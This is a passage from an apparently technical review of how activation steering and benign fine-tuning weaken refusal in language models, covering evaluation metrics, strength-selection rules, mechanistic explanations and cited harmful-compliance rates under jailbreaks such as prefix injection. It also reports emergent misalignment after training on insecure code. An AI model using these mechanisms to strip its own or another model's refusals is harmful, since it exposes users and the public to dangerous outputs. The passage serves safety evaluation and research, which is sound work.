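Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts the same as one from 0.20 to 0.60, since each closes half the gap to a perfect score. Siu and colleagues leave entanglement unscaled, because scaling would exaggerate a one-point loss from a score of 99%.

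Squaring the changes stops gains from cancelling losses, as they can in an ordinary average, but it also makes an improvement in safety count as much as an equal deterioration. Entanglement also doesn't show where the change occurred. It is 0.10 if steering moves one of 16 datasets by 40 points and leaves the others alone, which might mean that refusal has collapsed. It is also 0.10 if steering causes a mild drift of 10 points in all 16.

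In the separate results, entanglement was highest for social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and for moral and political judgement. For these, it exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and was about 5 on the other models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2 points in every case. Reasoning tests, which are among the most common checks on steered models, were therefore the least likely to reveal a problem here.

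Siu and colleagues use "refusal steering" to mean deliberately removing refusal, so its side effects are little evidence of what steering does when its purpose is harmless. Their hallucination results are more relevant. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given, and applied the vector only to prompts that resembled the intended ones. The model still began to comply with some harmful requests, became much more biased and made worse moral judgements. The benchmark's harmful requests are all direct, so it covers the general and control levels of selectivity but not refusal under attack.

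### Full results, limits and curves

The simplest alternative to a single score is to report all the changes side by side, as Goyal and Daumé do. Readers can then apply their own priorities, but the results don't show which method is best overall unless one is at least as good as the others on every measure.

With a limit, developers can rank settings without letting other gains offset safety losses. The developer sets the largest acceptable rise in harmful compliance, discards every setting that exceeds it, and picks the most effective setting from the rest. In the Llama-3.2-3B example, a limit of 10 points on extra successful attacks would rule out difference in means and admit the linear probe and partial orthogonalisation. A limit of 5 points would rule out all five methods. Choosing the limit is a value judgement, but the developer has to make it openly, whereas in an average the same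 judgement is hidden in the weights.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied such limits to general ability. It steered four models on seven behaviours with contrastive activation addition, allowing a loss of at most 1, 3 or 5 points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. To be cautious, it compared the limit with the bottom of the confidence interval rather than the measured loss. It then tested each chosen setting, unchanged, on new questions. The effect on the target behaviour carried over well, but only 37.5% of settings at the 1-point limit showed both a real effect and a loss within the limit. The share was 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

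Some of the failures at 1 point probably come from sampling error. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with no net loss. The margin of error is then about 1 point, so a setting that does no harm would often fail.

The same difficulty applies to limits on harmful compliance. By the 3/N rule, confirming a 1-point limit would take about 300 requests with no harmful answers. The limits Raj used do not cover harmful compliance, so a vector could satisfy them and still remove a model's refusals.

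With a trade-off curve, researchers don't have to choose weights or a limit in advance. They test a method at many strengths and plot its side effects against its target effect. One method is clearly better than another where its curve shows fewer side effects for the same target effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) plots these curves for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. No steering method had a stronger target effect than the paper's main prompting method without causing more side effects. Some steering methods beat prompting on the AxBench score, so their lead depended on side effects that the score omits.

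Yang and colleagues calculate the side-effect axis of these curves as an equally weighted average of losses on 11 measures, each expressed as a share of that measure's range. Harmful compliance is one of the 11, so a 33-point rise adds only 0.03 to the average. For comparison, A-PSR, a trained method with one of the strongest target effects, scored 0.12 on the larger model. False refusal is another of the 11, and improvements count as negative damage. A vector that makes the model less cautious with every request could therefore raise harmful compliance by 33 points, lower false refusals by 33 points, and leave the average unchanged.

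To check whether the equal weights mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. When the weights were nearly equal, or when every combination was equally likely, prompting remained unbeaten in at least 99.8% of cases. When a few measures received most of the weight, the share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares mainly about harmful compliance would weight the measures this way, so the result is least certain for them. The rankings of methods by false refusals also correlated weakly or even negatively with the rankings on most other measures. A separate curve for each safety measure would therefore be more useful than a combined one.

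### Choosing the steering strength

The results of any comparison at a single setting depend on how the researchers chose the strength. Goyal and Daumé tried several strengths and kept the one with the highest value of this difference on their validation data:

share of pseudo-harmful prompts answered − share of harmful requests answered

The rule is sensible for reducing over-refusal, because it penalises a vector that makes the model answer everything. But it lets one more harmless answer per hundred offset one more harmful answer per hundred. In the threshold model, with a threshold of 1.5 and average scores of 1 for pseudo-harmful prompts and 3 for harmful ones, the unsteered model answers 69.1% of the pseudo-harmful prompts and 6.7% of the harmful requests. Steering that lowers every score by 0.5 raises these shares to 84.1% and 15.9%. The difference between them grows from 62 to 68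 points, so this setting scores best under the rule even though harmful compliance has more than doubled.

The rule also uses only direct requests, so it does not penalize a strength that fails under attack. Goyal and Daumé consider adding jailbreak prompts to the tuning data but warn that the protection might not extend to new attacks.

Other selection rules include no safety check. Wu and colleagues choose the strength with the best overall score on half of their instructions and report the result on the other half, which at least keeps the choice from inflating the final score. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the layers and strength that produced the most readable replies showing the target behaviour. One of their targets was refusal, which they tested on generic questions, so a model that refused every harmless question would have had a perfect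 score. This rule is reasonable for studying where good vectors come from, but it would be a poor way to choose a setting for deployment.

Siu and colleagues choose the most effective setting after discarding any that noticeably changes the model's predictions on ordinary Alpaca instructions. Removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement when they steered refusal or hallucination. The filter evidently prevents some side effects, but it can't detect a change that appears only on harmful requests.

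Even with a good selection rule, methods differ in their target effect, and a method with a smaller effect will usually look safer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the supervised vector had the smallest loss under attack, but it also had the smallest gain on PHTest and made over-refusal worse on OR-Bench. Goyal and Daumé note that the largest gains often come with the largest losses of robustness. A fair comparison therefore adjusts the steering strengths until the target effects are equal. Suppose method A adds 10 points to the target behaviour and 8 to attack success, while method B adds 20 and 12. If B at a lower strength adds 10 points to the target behaviour and only 5 to attack success, it is safer than A for the same target effect, even though it raised attack success more at its original strength.

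Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement in one of their summaries, but this ratio is not an adequate substitute. It assumes that side effects grow in proportion to the target effect, and it can favour methods that do very little. One method for reducing bias had ratios above 7 on two models, among the highest in the study, although no such method achieved 20% of the possible improvement.

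### What multiple-choice, English and single-turn tests miss

Multiple-choice tests are popular because they take little compute and need no judge. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses them to measure both the target behaviour and general ability. But they measure only the model's preference between a few options. A written answer can run to hundreds of tokens, which gives a steered model many more chances to go wrong. Multiple-choice tests also can't measure harmful compliance directly, because it occurs in the model's written answers.

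To see how much the multiple-choice benchmarks had missed, Raj kept the settings fixed and tested the model on school mathematics problems with worked answers, prediction of ordinary text, and open-ended questions. Some settings that had met the limits on the multiple-choice benchmarks still damaged abilities those benchmarks didn't test, and the intended effects carried over unevenly to written answers.

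Multiple-choice tests can also misjudge the target effect. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which option A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then moved the labels to different letters and applied the same vectors. Steering mostly favoured the letter originally paired with the target answer, even though that letter now had a different meaning. In one rearrangement, it raised the model's preference for the old letter by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale and lowered its preference for the target answer itself by 0.33. On a different dataset of moral judgements, the effect depended more on the meaning than the letter, so the problem varies by task.

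A vector that makes a model more likely to choose particular letters could also change the model's score on a multiple-choice exam without changing the knowledge stored in it. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini towards refusal, it chose option C more often, which may have contributed to the fall in its MMLU score.

There is also evidence for multiple-choice tests. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) relied mainly on them, citing earlier findings that a model's multiple-choice preferences generally match its written behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared multiple-choice and written tests directly and found that difference in means did best on most datasets in both. By contrast, Gao and colleagues had judges score 918 written answers from models steered on hallucination, refusal and sycophancy,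 and found that the two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions. Multiple-choice tests may still be good enough to rank methods by their effect on the target behaviour, but they may not reliably find side effects, which the supporting studies did not set out to compare.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) rates written answers much as AxBench does, but it leaves out safety-critical topics and multi-turn conversations. Tests in English can also understate the damage steering does in other languages. Yang and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma model with difference-in-means vectors and compared English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. The target effect was almost the same across languages, at 0.31 points on the two-point scale. But fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and by an average of 0.58 in the other languages, while relevance fell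 by 0.27 and 0.61.

The number of turns scored also matters. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests steered models on whole agent tasks, scoring both safety and task completion, and reports a difference that scoring only the first turn would have missed.

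## Why steering weakens refusal

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why steering weakens refusal. Steering may push activations against the refusal direction, change the first few tokens of the reply, make the model represent harmful requests as harmless, or disrupt the model's computation more generally. More than one can be true, since a push against the refusal direction could change the opening tokens. But the explanations have different implications for which vectors are dangerous and whether a developer could recognise a dangerous one without testing it.

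### Overlap with the refusal direction

The threshold picture gives a precise prediction if the harm score is linear. Suppose the model refuses when w·h is above a threshold, where w is the direction in which the model represents harm and the dot product w·h measures how far the activation h extends along it. Steering replaces h with h + αv, and the new score, as Xiong and colleagues point out, is:

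w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

The shift, α(w·v), is the same for every request. If w has length one, w·v is the length of v times the cosine of the angle between w and v. A vector at right angles to w does not change the scores, and one with a negative cosine lowers them all.

Li and colleagues tested this with their nine trait vectors. They computed each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, choosing the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. They then measured how fast harmful compliance, C, rises with the strength of each trait vector:

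slope = [C(1.5) − C(−1.5)] / 3

Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts this slope from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives R², the share of the variation in slopes that the line accounts for.

| Model | Direct requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
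| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main results cover only prefix injection, where R² is at least 0.85 in five models and close to zero in the smallest, the 3B model. This exception is probably unimportant, because steering changed the 3B model's harmful compliance under that attack by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little change to predict. The relation appears in this model in the other two tests.

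Each line is fitted to only nine points, so the exact values are uncertain. For example, a correlation of −0.93 (an R² of about 0.87) has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.99 to −0.70. But 17 of the 18 lines slope in the expected direction and are statistically significant, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The regression slope also cannot detect damage that comes from pushing the activations in any direction, because that damage doesn't depend on the vector's sign. For example, if a vector raises harmful compliance by five points at both α = 1.5 and α = −1.5, the two changes cancel and the slope is zero.

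To test for causation, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction r̂ (r scaled to length one) and steered with the remainder:

v⊥ = v − (v·r̂)r̂

The remainder still produced most of the average change in harmful compliance, which shrank by only 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in the 3B model. In Qwen2.5-14B under prefix injection, the change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. If refusal depended only on a linear score along r̂, the remainder would have had no effect on it. Li and Kasneci found similar results in two of their three models, where removing the refusal direction closed 13% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 15% (Llama-3.1-8B) of the gap between the steered and unsteered rates. In the third, Qwen2.5-14B, it closed 45%. Removing a direction learned for the purpose closed most or all of the gap in all three.

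These results are the main problem for the simple version of the explanation. They are consistent with the regression, because R² measures how well the cosine predicts differences in damage between vectors, not how much of that damage the component along r̂ causes. If vectors that oppose r̂ also tend to oppose other directions involved in refusal, the cosine will predict the damage well even though the component along r̂ causes only a fraction of it.

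### Several refusal directions

There is good evidence for these other directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required that adding a direction make the model refuse harmless requests, and that deleting it make the model answer harmful ones while leaving its harmless answers unchanged. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

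λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the basis vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction in the cone controls refusal, so a steering vector can be at right angles to one refusal direction and still oppose another.

If k separate directions contributed equally to the loss of refusals, removing one would reduce that loss by 1/k. A reduction of 15% to 25% in the removal experiment would then imply four to seven directions. The contributions are probably unequal, so this is only a rough illustration, but a plausible number of directions could explain why most of the loss remains.

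The standard refusal direction, computed as a difference in means, may also be a poor estimate of any single refusal direction. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted it from Gemma-2-2B, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 55.8 to 47.8. Deleting their optimised direction lowered the score only to 51.4. Across seven models, deleting the optimised directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less. The difference in means therefore seems to capture features unrelated to refusal. Li and colleagues used a difference-in-means direction in their removal experiment.

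Removing every known refusal direction from a steering vector might still not be enough to preserve refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that two directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers combine them. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own results, that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a push along the refusal direction.

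*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that different refusal directions produce much the same trade-off between the two error rates, but the directions can differ in other ways. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares a direction for refusals due to missing knowledge with one for refusals due to safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, though the size of the increase varied widely between model families. In a matched pair of prompts, the knowledge direction produced more refusals that cited uncertainty, while the safety direction produced more that cited danger.

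Vectors that point in different directions can still have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues found that their refusal vectors worked through largely the same connections, and that roughly a tenth of the model's connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect of steering.

They also traced how that effect spreads through attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, while attention values determine what information it takes from them. Freezing the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average, but freezing the values reduced it by 64%. The steered model therefore attends to largely the same tokens but takes different information from them. These vectors were built to control refusal, so the study doesn't establish that a JSON or trait vector works through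 the same connections.

### The first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a reply y to a request x is therefore a product, which Xiong and colleagues split after the first k tokens:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

They argue that the first factor acts as a gate. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, while one that opens with an offer to help usually goes on to help. They take this idea from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024), which argues that safety alignment is shallow, meaning that refusal training mainly changes how a model begins its reply and does much less to stop it from continuing a harmful answer once one has begun. If so, a steering vector would only need to change the first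 few tokens to produce a whole harmful answer.

To find where steering has its effect, Xiong and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models at each position in a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens s of p(s) × log[p(s)/q(s)]

Suppose the unsteered model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and an offer to help 5% of the time, and steering changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.33. If the probabilities of two words later in the reply change only from 90% and 10% to 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. Plotting the divergence for each token therefore shows where steering changes the model's choices within the reply.

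The harmful text consisted of 125 harmful answers that another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave to HarmBench requests. These answers were each run through Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, with and without steering. For both the compliance vector and the JSON vector, the divergence between the steered and unsteered models was largest over the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

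This pattern fits the explanation, but other causes could produce it too. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, not whether they move away from refusal. A JSON vector is supposed to change the opening, since a JSON answer usually begins with a bracket. The method also feeds both models the same harmful answer. After a few sentences, that text largely determines what comes next, so the models would tend to agree under any intervention. The missing comparison is a random vector of equal length. If it produced the same early peak, the peak would be weak evidence of an effect specific to these vectors.

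Li and Kasneci provide better evidence, although they were not testing this explanation. When they trained their repair for steering vectors, they scored safety only on the first four tokens of each reply, by comparing the probabilities of words typical of refusals. This signal was enough for the repaired vectors to restore most or all of the lost safety when a judge scored complete replies.

The effect of steering under prefix injection is consistent with the same explanation. In one example from Li and colleagues, the attack told Qwen2.5-14B how to begin its answer. The unsteered model ignored this instruction and refused. When steered towards sycophancy, the model began as instructed and then gave a harmful answer. The steered model still refused the same request without the attack.

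But Korznikov and colleagues found that some steered replies opened like a refusal, with a disclaimer, and then gave harmful content. The strict form of the explanation, in which the opening determines whether the reply is harmful, can't account for these replies. Steering must also have affected what the model wrote after the opening.

The early-token explanation may also help explain why refusal in many models seems to depend on a single direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training a model on more varied refusal openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and make it harder to disable by deleting one direction. If most models learn to refuse with a few stock phrases, the single refusal direction may partly be a direction for starting one of those phrases. A steering vector that makes those phrases less likely would then also overlap with the refusal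 direction, and the first two explanations would describe the same event.

This account is harder to apply to models that reason before answering, because their first tokens begin the reasoning, not the reply. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, and computes refusal directions at the end of the instruction and at the end of the reasoning. Most of the evidence on early tokens comes from older models that answer immediately, so it may not apply to current ones.

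### Harmful requests that come to resemble harmless ones

Xiong and colleagues also propose that steering makes the model's internal representations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. They showed that a linear classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy at every layer of the unsteered Llama-3-8B. They then plotted layer-30 activations in two dimensions using t-SNE and drew a line between the harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2%.

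The map is weak evidence for that claim. A t-SNE map is designed to keep near neighbours together but does not preserve distances or directions, so a line on the map does not correspond to any boundary the model uses. Adding a vector at right angles to the harm direction leaves w·h unchanged, but the map might still place the steered points on the other side of the line. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the projection is qualitative and the line only illustrative.

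The crossing rates also match the model's behaviour poorly. The two vectors pushed almost equal shares of prompts across the line, but Llama-3-8B gave nearly twice as many harmful answers to direct requests with the compliance vector as with the JSON vector. Either the model still refuses many prompts that cross the line, or the line does not measure what determines refusal.

A further problem is that the map compares steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones. In use, steering applies to both. If a developer adds the same vector to two activations, h₁ and h₂, the difference between them does not change:

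(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

Adding a constant vector shifts the harmful and harmless groups equally at the steered layer, so they can merge only in later layers, through non-linear steps. This shift makes the model less cautious but doesn't by itself make it worse at telling the two groups apart.

The JSON vector is different because Xiong and colleagues recompute its strength at each position to bring every activation to the same level along the vector. If u is the vector scaled to length one and z̄ is the target level, the steered activation satisfies h̃·u = z̄ for every prompt, so any difference between harmful and harmless prompts along u disappears. If u overlaps with the harm direction, this erases some of the information that separates the two kinds of prompt. The overlap, and therefore the amount erased, would be easy to measure.

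Goyal and Daumé present a similar plot for a different purpose. They projected activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B onto the first two principal components, the two directions along which the activations vary most. Harmful requests with a jailbreak added lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. Unlike t-SNE, this projection is linear, so it preserves distances along the two plotted directions. But two groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

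The jailbreak, not steering, moves the requests in this plot. This shift helps explain why steering does so much more damage under attack. In the threshold model from earlier sections, suppose the threshold is 1.5, direct harmful requests have an average score of 4, and a jailbreak lowers that average to 2. If steering lowers every score by 0.5, the rates change as follows.

| | Average score before steering | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
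|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 4 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Jailbreak attacks | 2 | 30.9% | 50.0% |

The same shift adds less than 2 points on direct requests but 19 points under attack. This resembles the results for Qwen2.5-14B, where trait vectors had about six times as much effect under prefix injection as on direct requests. The attack has already removed most of the safety margin, so no special interaction between steering and the attack is needed to explain the larger effect.

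Stated this way, the explanation is hard to distinguish from the first one, because moving towards the harmless side of a linear boundary means moving against w. The two differ only if steering makes the model lose information about which requests are harmful. Researchers could test this by training a linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's full activations under steering. If the classifier separates them as well as one does without steering, the model has kept the information and steering has changed how the model uses it.

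### General disturbance

The fourth explanation is that refusal is fragile, and any sufficiently strong push can break it. The main evidence is that random vectors cause harmful compliance. Korznikov and colleagues also checked whether their most harmful autoencoder features work by opposing the refusal direction. The 30 most harmful features were nearly orthogonal to that direction, with a mean cosine of 0.027 and a spread of 0.021. The researchers conclude that these features must interfere with refusal in a more complex, non-linear way.

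Whether 0.027 is small depends on what chance would produce. Take a fixed direction and a random one, both of length one, in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream. The squares of the random vector's cosines with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/4,096, and the typical cosine is the square root of that:

√(1/4,096) = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

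The seven worst features listed by Korznikov and colleagues align with the refusal direction about as closely as random directions would. Their cosines with it average 0.0127, ignoring sign, compared with 0.0125 for random directions, about 95% of which fall between −0.031 and 0.031. Four of the seven cosines are positive and three are negative, so the features don't consistently oppose refusal either. The full group of 30 overlaps with the refusal direction more than chance would predict, but the overlap is still slight.

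A small cosine can matter if the vector is long. In the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the steering vector was 0.75 times as long as an average activation. A typical random vector of that length shifts the activation along the refusal direction by 0.75/64, or about 1.2% of an average activation's length. Could shifts that small explain the results on their own?

Small random shifts could break refusal if safety margins were extremely thin. If the shifts follow a normal distribution and each category behaves like a single typical request, the compliance rates under random steering for fraud (13%) and economic harm (0.1%) imply margins of about 1.3% and 3.6% of an activation's length. A vector of the same length with a cosine of −0.1 would then shift scores by 7.5% of an activation's length and break refusal on almost every request. Researchers could check this by measuring the margins directly.

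Two other findings count against a single linear score. Korznikov and colleagues found no fixed order in which requests stopped being refused. Success in one category was also a poor guide to success in another, with both random vectors and autoencoder features. If one score determined refusal, a vector strong enough to break refusal on a firmly refused request would also break it on nearly all requests closer to the threshold. Whether a vector breaks refusal seems to depend on the particular combination of vector and request.

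The other finding is that 817 of 1,000 autoencoder features broke refusal on at least one request, which is more than a linear score would suggest. On a linear score, a vector that lowers the score when added must raise it when subtracted, so about half of all random directions lower it. Only those can break refusal, because the model refused all 100 requests before steering. The 387 of 1,000 random vectors that broke refusal on at least five requests are within this limit. The autoencoder features need not be spread evenly around the refusal direction, so their higher count isn't decisive, but they would have to be strongly biased against refusal to produce it. Steering with each vector and then with its opposite would be a simple test, since only one of the two can break refusal if the score is linear.

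Steering in any direction could weaken refusal by diluting the original activation. A random vector is almost at right angles to the activation, so by Pythagoras' theorem, adding one that is 0.75 times as long multiplies the activation's length by about √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25. Each layer of a modern transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the original content, including any signal of harm, reaches the next layer at about 80% of its usual strength. Random vectors of the same length would all dilute the activation about equally, so dilution alone can't explain why different vectors break refusal on different requests.

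General disturbance also doesn't easily explain why steering leaves so much else intact. At the strength used for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's MMLU score fell by less than 1%. Refusal may be more fragile than knowledge, but that would itself need explaining. General disturbance also doesn't explain why the sign of a trait vector matters, or why 183 autoencoder features broke no refusals.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) provides more direct evidence against the idea that any disturbance is enough to weaken refusal. The paper separates a steering vector into a "sharp" part, which lies in directions of high curvature, and a cleaned remainder. When used against refusal, the sharp part was the least effective. With it, Qwen2.5-7B fully complied with only 2% of harmful requests and gave many incoherent partial answers, while Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with none. The cleaned vector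 worked better than the original, raising the share of replies that were not refusals from 68% to 80% in Qwen and from 33% to 40% in Llama. If any disturbance were enough, removing the sharp part should not have helped. However, these vectors deliberately target refusal, and random vectors may work differently.

### Non-linear effects

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges the threshold picture's assumption that steering harder in the same direction produces more of the same effect. Hewitt used optimisation to learn a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors steered the model towards different tasks when applied separately, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

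If steering vectors can behave this way, developers can't be sure how a vector will act at one strength from a cosine similarity or from a test at another strength. Two vectors that each pass a safety test might also fail when combined. Hewitt therefore recommends relying on thorough evaluation instead of geometry.

Hewitt's vectors were trained to have these properties, so they show what is possible, not what is common. Hewitt anticipates this objection and argues that differences in means and autoencoder features are no more natural than vectors learned by optimisation. That may be right, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary vector changes its effect with strength. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and the close fit that Li and colleagues found suggests that trait vectors come fairly close to this over the range they tested.

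Steering strength may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Kasneci trained their repair with weak steering because a model's response is then roughly proportional to α. Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors and autoencoder features that were most of the length of a typical activation, and the response is much less likely to be proportional at that strength.

### Conflicting findings and how to resolve them

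The sharpest conflict is between the regression of Li and colleagues, in which overlap with the refusal direction predicts the loss of safety, and the finding of Korznikov and colleagues that the worst features barely overlap with it. The two studies used different models, vectors and steering strengths, and they also differ in which vectors they analysed. Li and colleagues included all nine of their vectors, even those that made the model safer, while Korznikov and colleagues examined only the 30 worst of 1,000 features, so they can't tell whether the harmless features had different cosines with the refusal direction. Running the same regression on all 1,000 features would make the results comparable.

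Cheng and colleagues' results also show that vectors with a cosine of 0.10 can work through the same connections, so a vector can act on refusal without closely matching the refusal direction. But 0.10 is about five times the cosine expected by chance in models of the size they tested, whereas the worst autoencoder features have cosines near the chance level.

One experiment could separate overlap from disturbance. Researchers would build vectors of equal length that differ only in their cosine, c, with the refusal direction r̂:

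v(c) = c r̂ + √(1 − c²) u

Here u is a random direction at right angles to r̂, and both have length one. Researchers would draw many values of u, vary c from about −0.3 to 0.3, and steer one model at one layer on several hundred harmful requests. If only overlap with r̂ matters, harmful compliance will stay at the unsteered baseline when c is zero and rise as c becomes negative. If only disturbance matters, compliance will be above the baseline by the same amount at every value of c. If both matter, compliance will already be above the baseline when c is zero and will still rise as c becomes negative. The increase over the baseline at c = 0 would measure the damage that r̂ cannot explain.

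Some of that damage could still come from other refusal directions. Researchers could measure how much by repeating the experiment with u at right angles to a whole cone of them, as well as to r̂. They could then plot the JSON vector and the trait vectors, scaled to the same length, on the same graph. A vector well above the curve would be doing damage through something other than its overlap with r̂ or the disturbance that any vector causes.

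Researchers could test the early-token explanation by steering only the first ten tokens of the reply in one condition and only the later tokens in another, leaving the request unsteered in both. If the opening determines whether the model complies, steering the first ten tokens will cause nearly all the harmful compliance and steering the later tokens almost none. Some replies begin with a disclaimer and then comply, which suggests that steering the later tokens would cause some harmful compliance. The number of such replies would show how often the opening fails to determine the outcome.

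## How the damage compares with that from fine-tuning

Instead of steering a model, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. Suppose each example pairs a request u with a wanted answer a, and θ stands for the model's weights. Fine-tuning searches for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum over all examples of −log P(a | u; θ + Δθ)

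Fine-tuning trains a model to minimise a loss, which falls as the answers in the training examples become more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Unless the examples include refusals, the loss doesn't penalise the model for refusing harmful requests less often, so training can look successful while the model becomes less safe.

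### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-compliance rate from 1.8% to 91.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% in Llama 2. Ten examples raised the rates to 88.8% and 50.0%, respectively.

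Their experiments with ordinary data matter more to a well-meaning developer. They trained the models for one pass through public datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions, and LLaVA-Instruct, which concerns images.

| Model | Training data | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
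| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly, leaving GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate at about 20% to 22%.

After fine-tuning, models were most likely to comply with requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with random vectors, it also complied most often with requests about fraud, but economic harm was among the categories where it complied least. Fine-tuning and steering may therefore expose different gaps in refusal training, although the models differed too.

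Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The main experiments used LoRA on seven models. Training on 1,600 Alpaca examples raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, with a median rise of 22 points. Dolly caused a rise of at least 10 points in 18 runs, and a set of programming instructions did in 15.

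Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after this training, compared with 34% to 59% after training on the three instruction datasets. But fine-tuning on a narrow task can still weaken refusal. Training on the mathematics problems raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

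The damage from fine-tuning also varies with the random seed. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, and the rates differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer who fine-tunes a model twice on the same data may therefore get one version that still refuses and another that often doesn't.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also do damage that a test of direct harmful requests may miss. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave toxic and otherwise misaligned answers to general questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to the follow-up *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code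 as educational, so the apparent purpose of the code seems to matter. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak because an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests.

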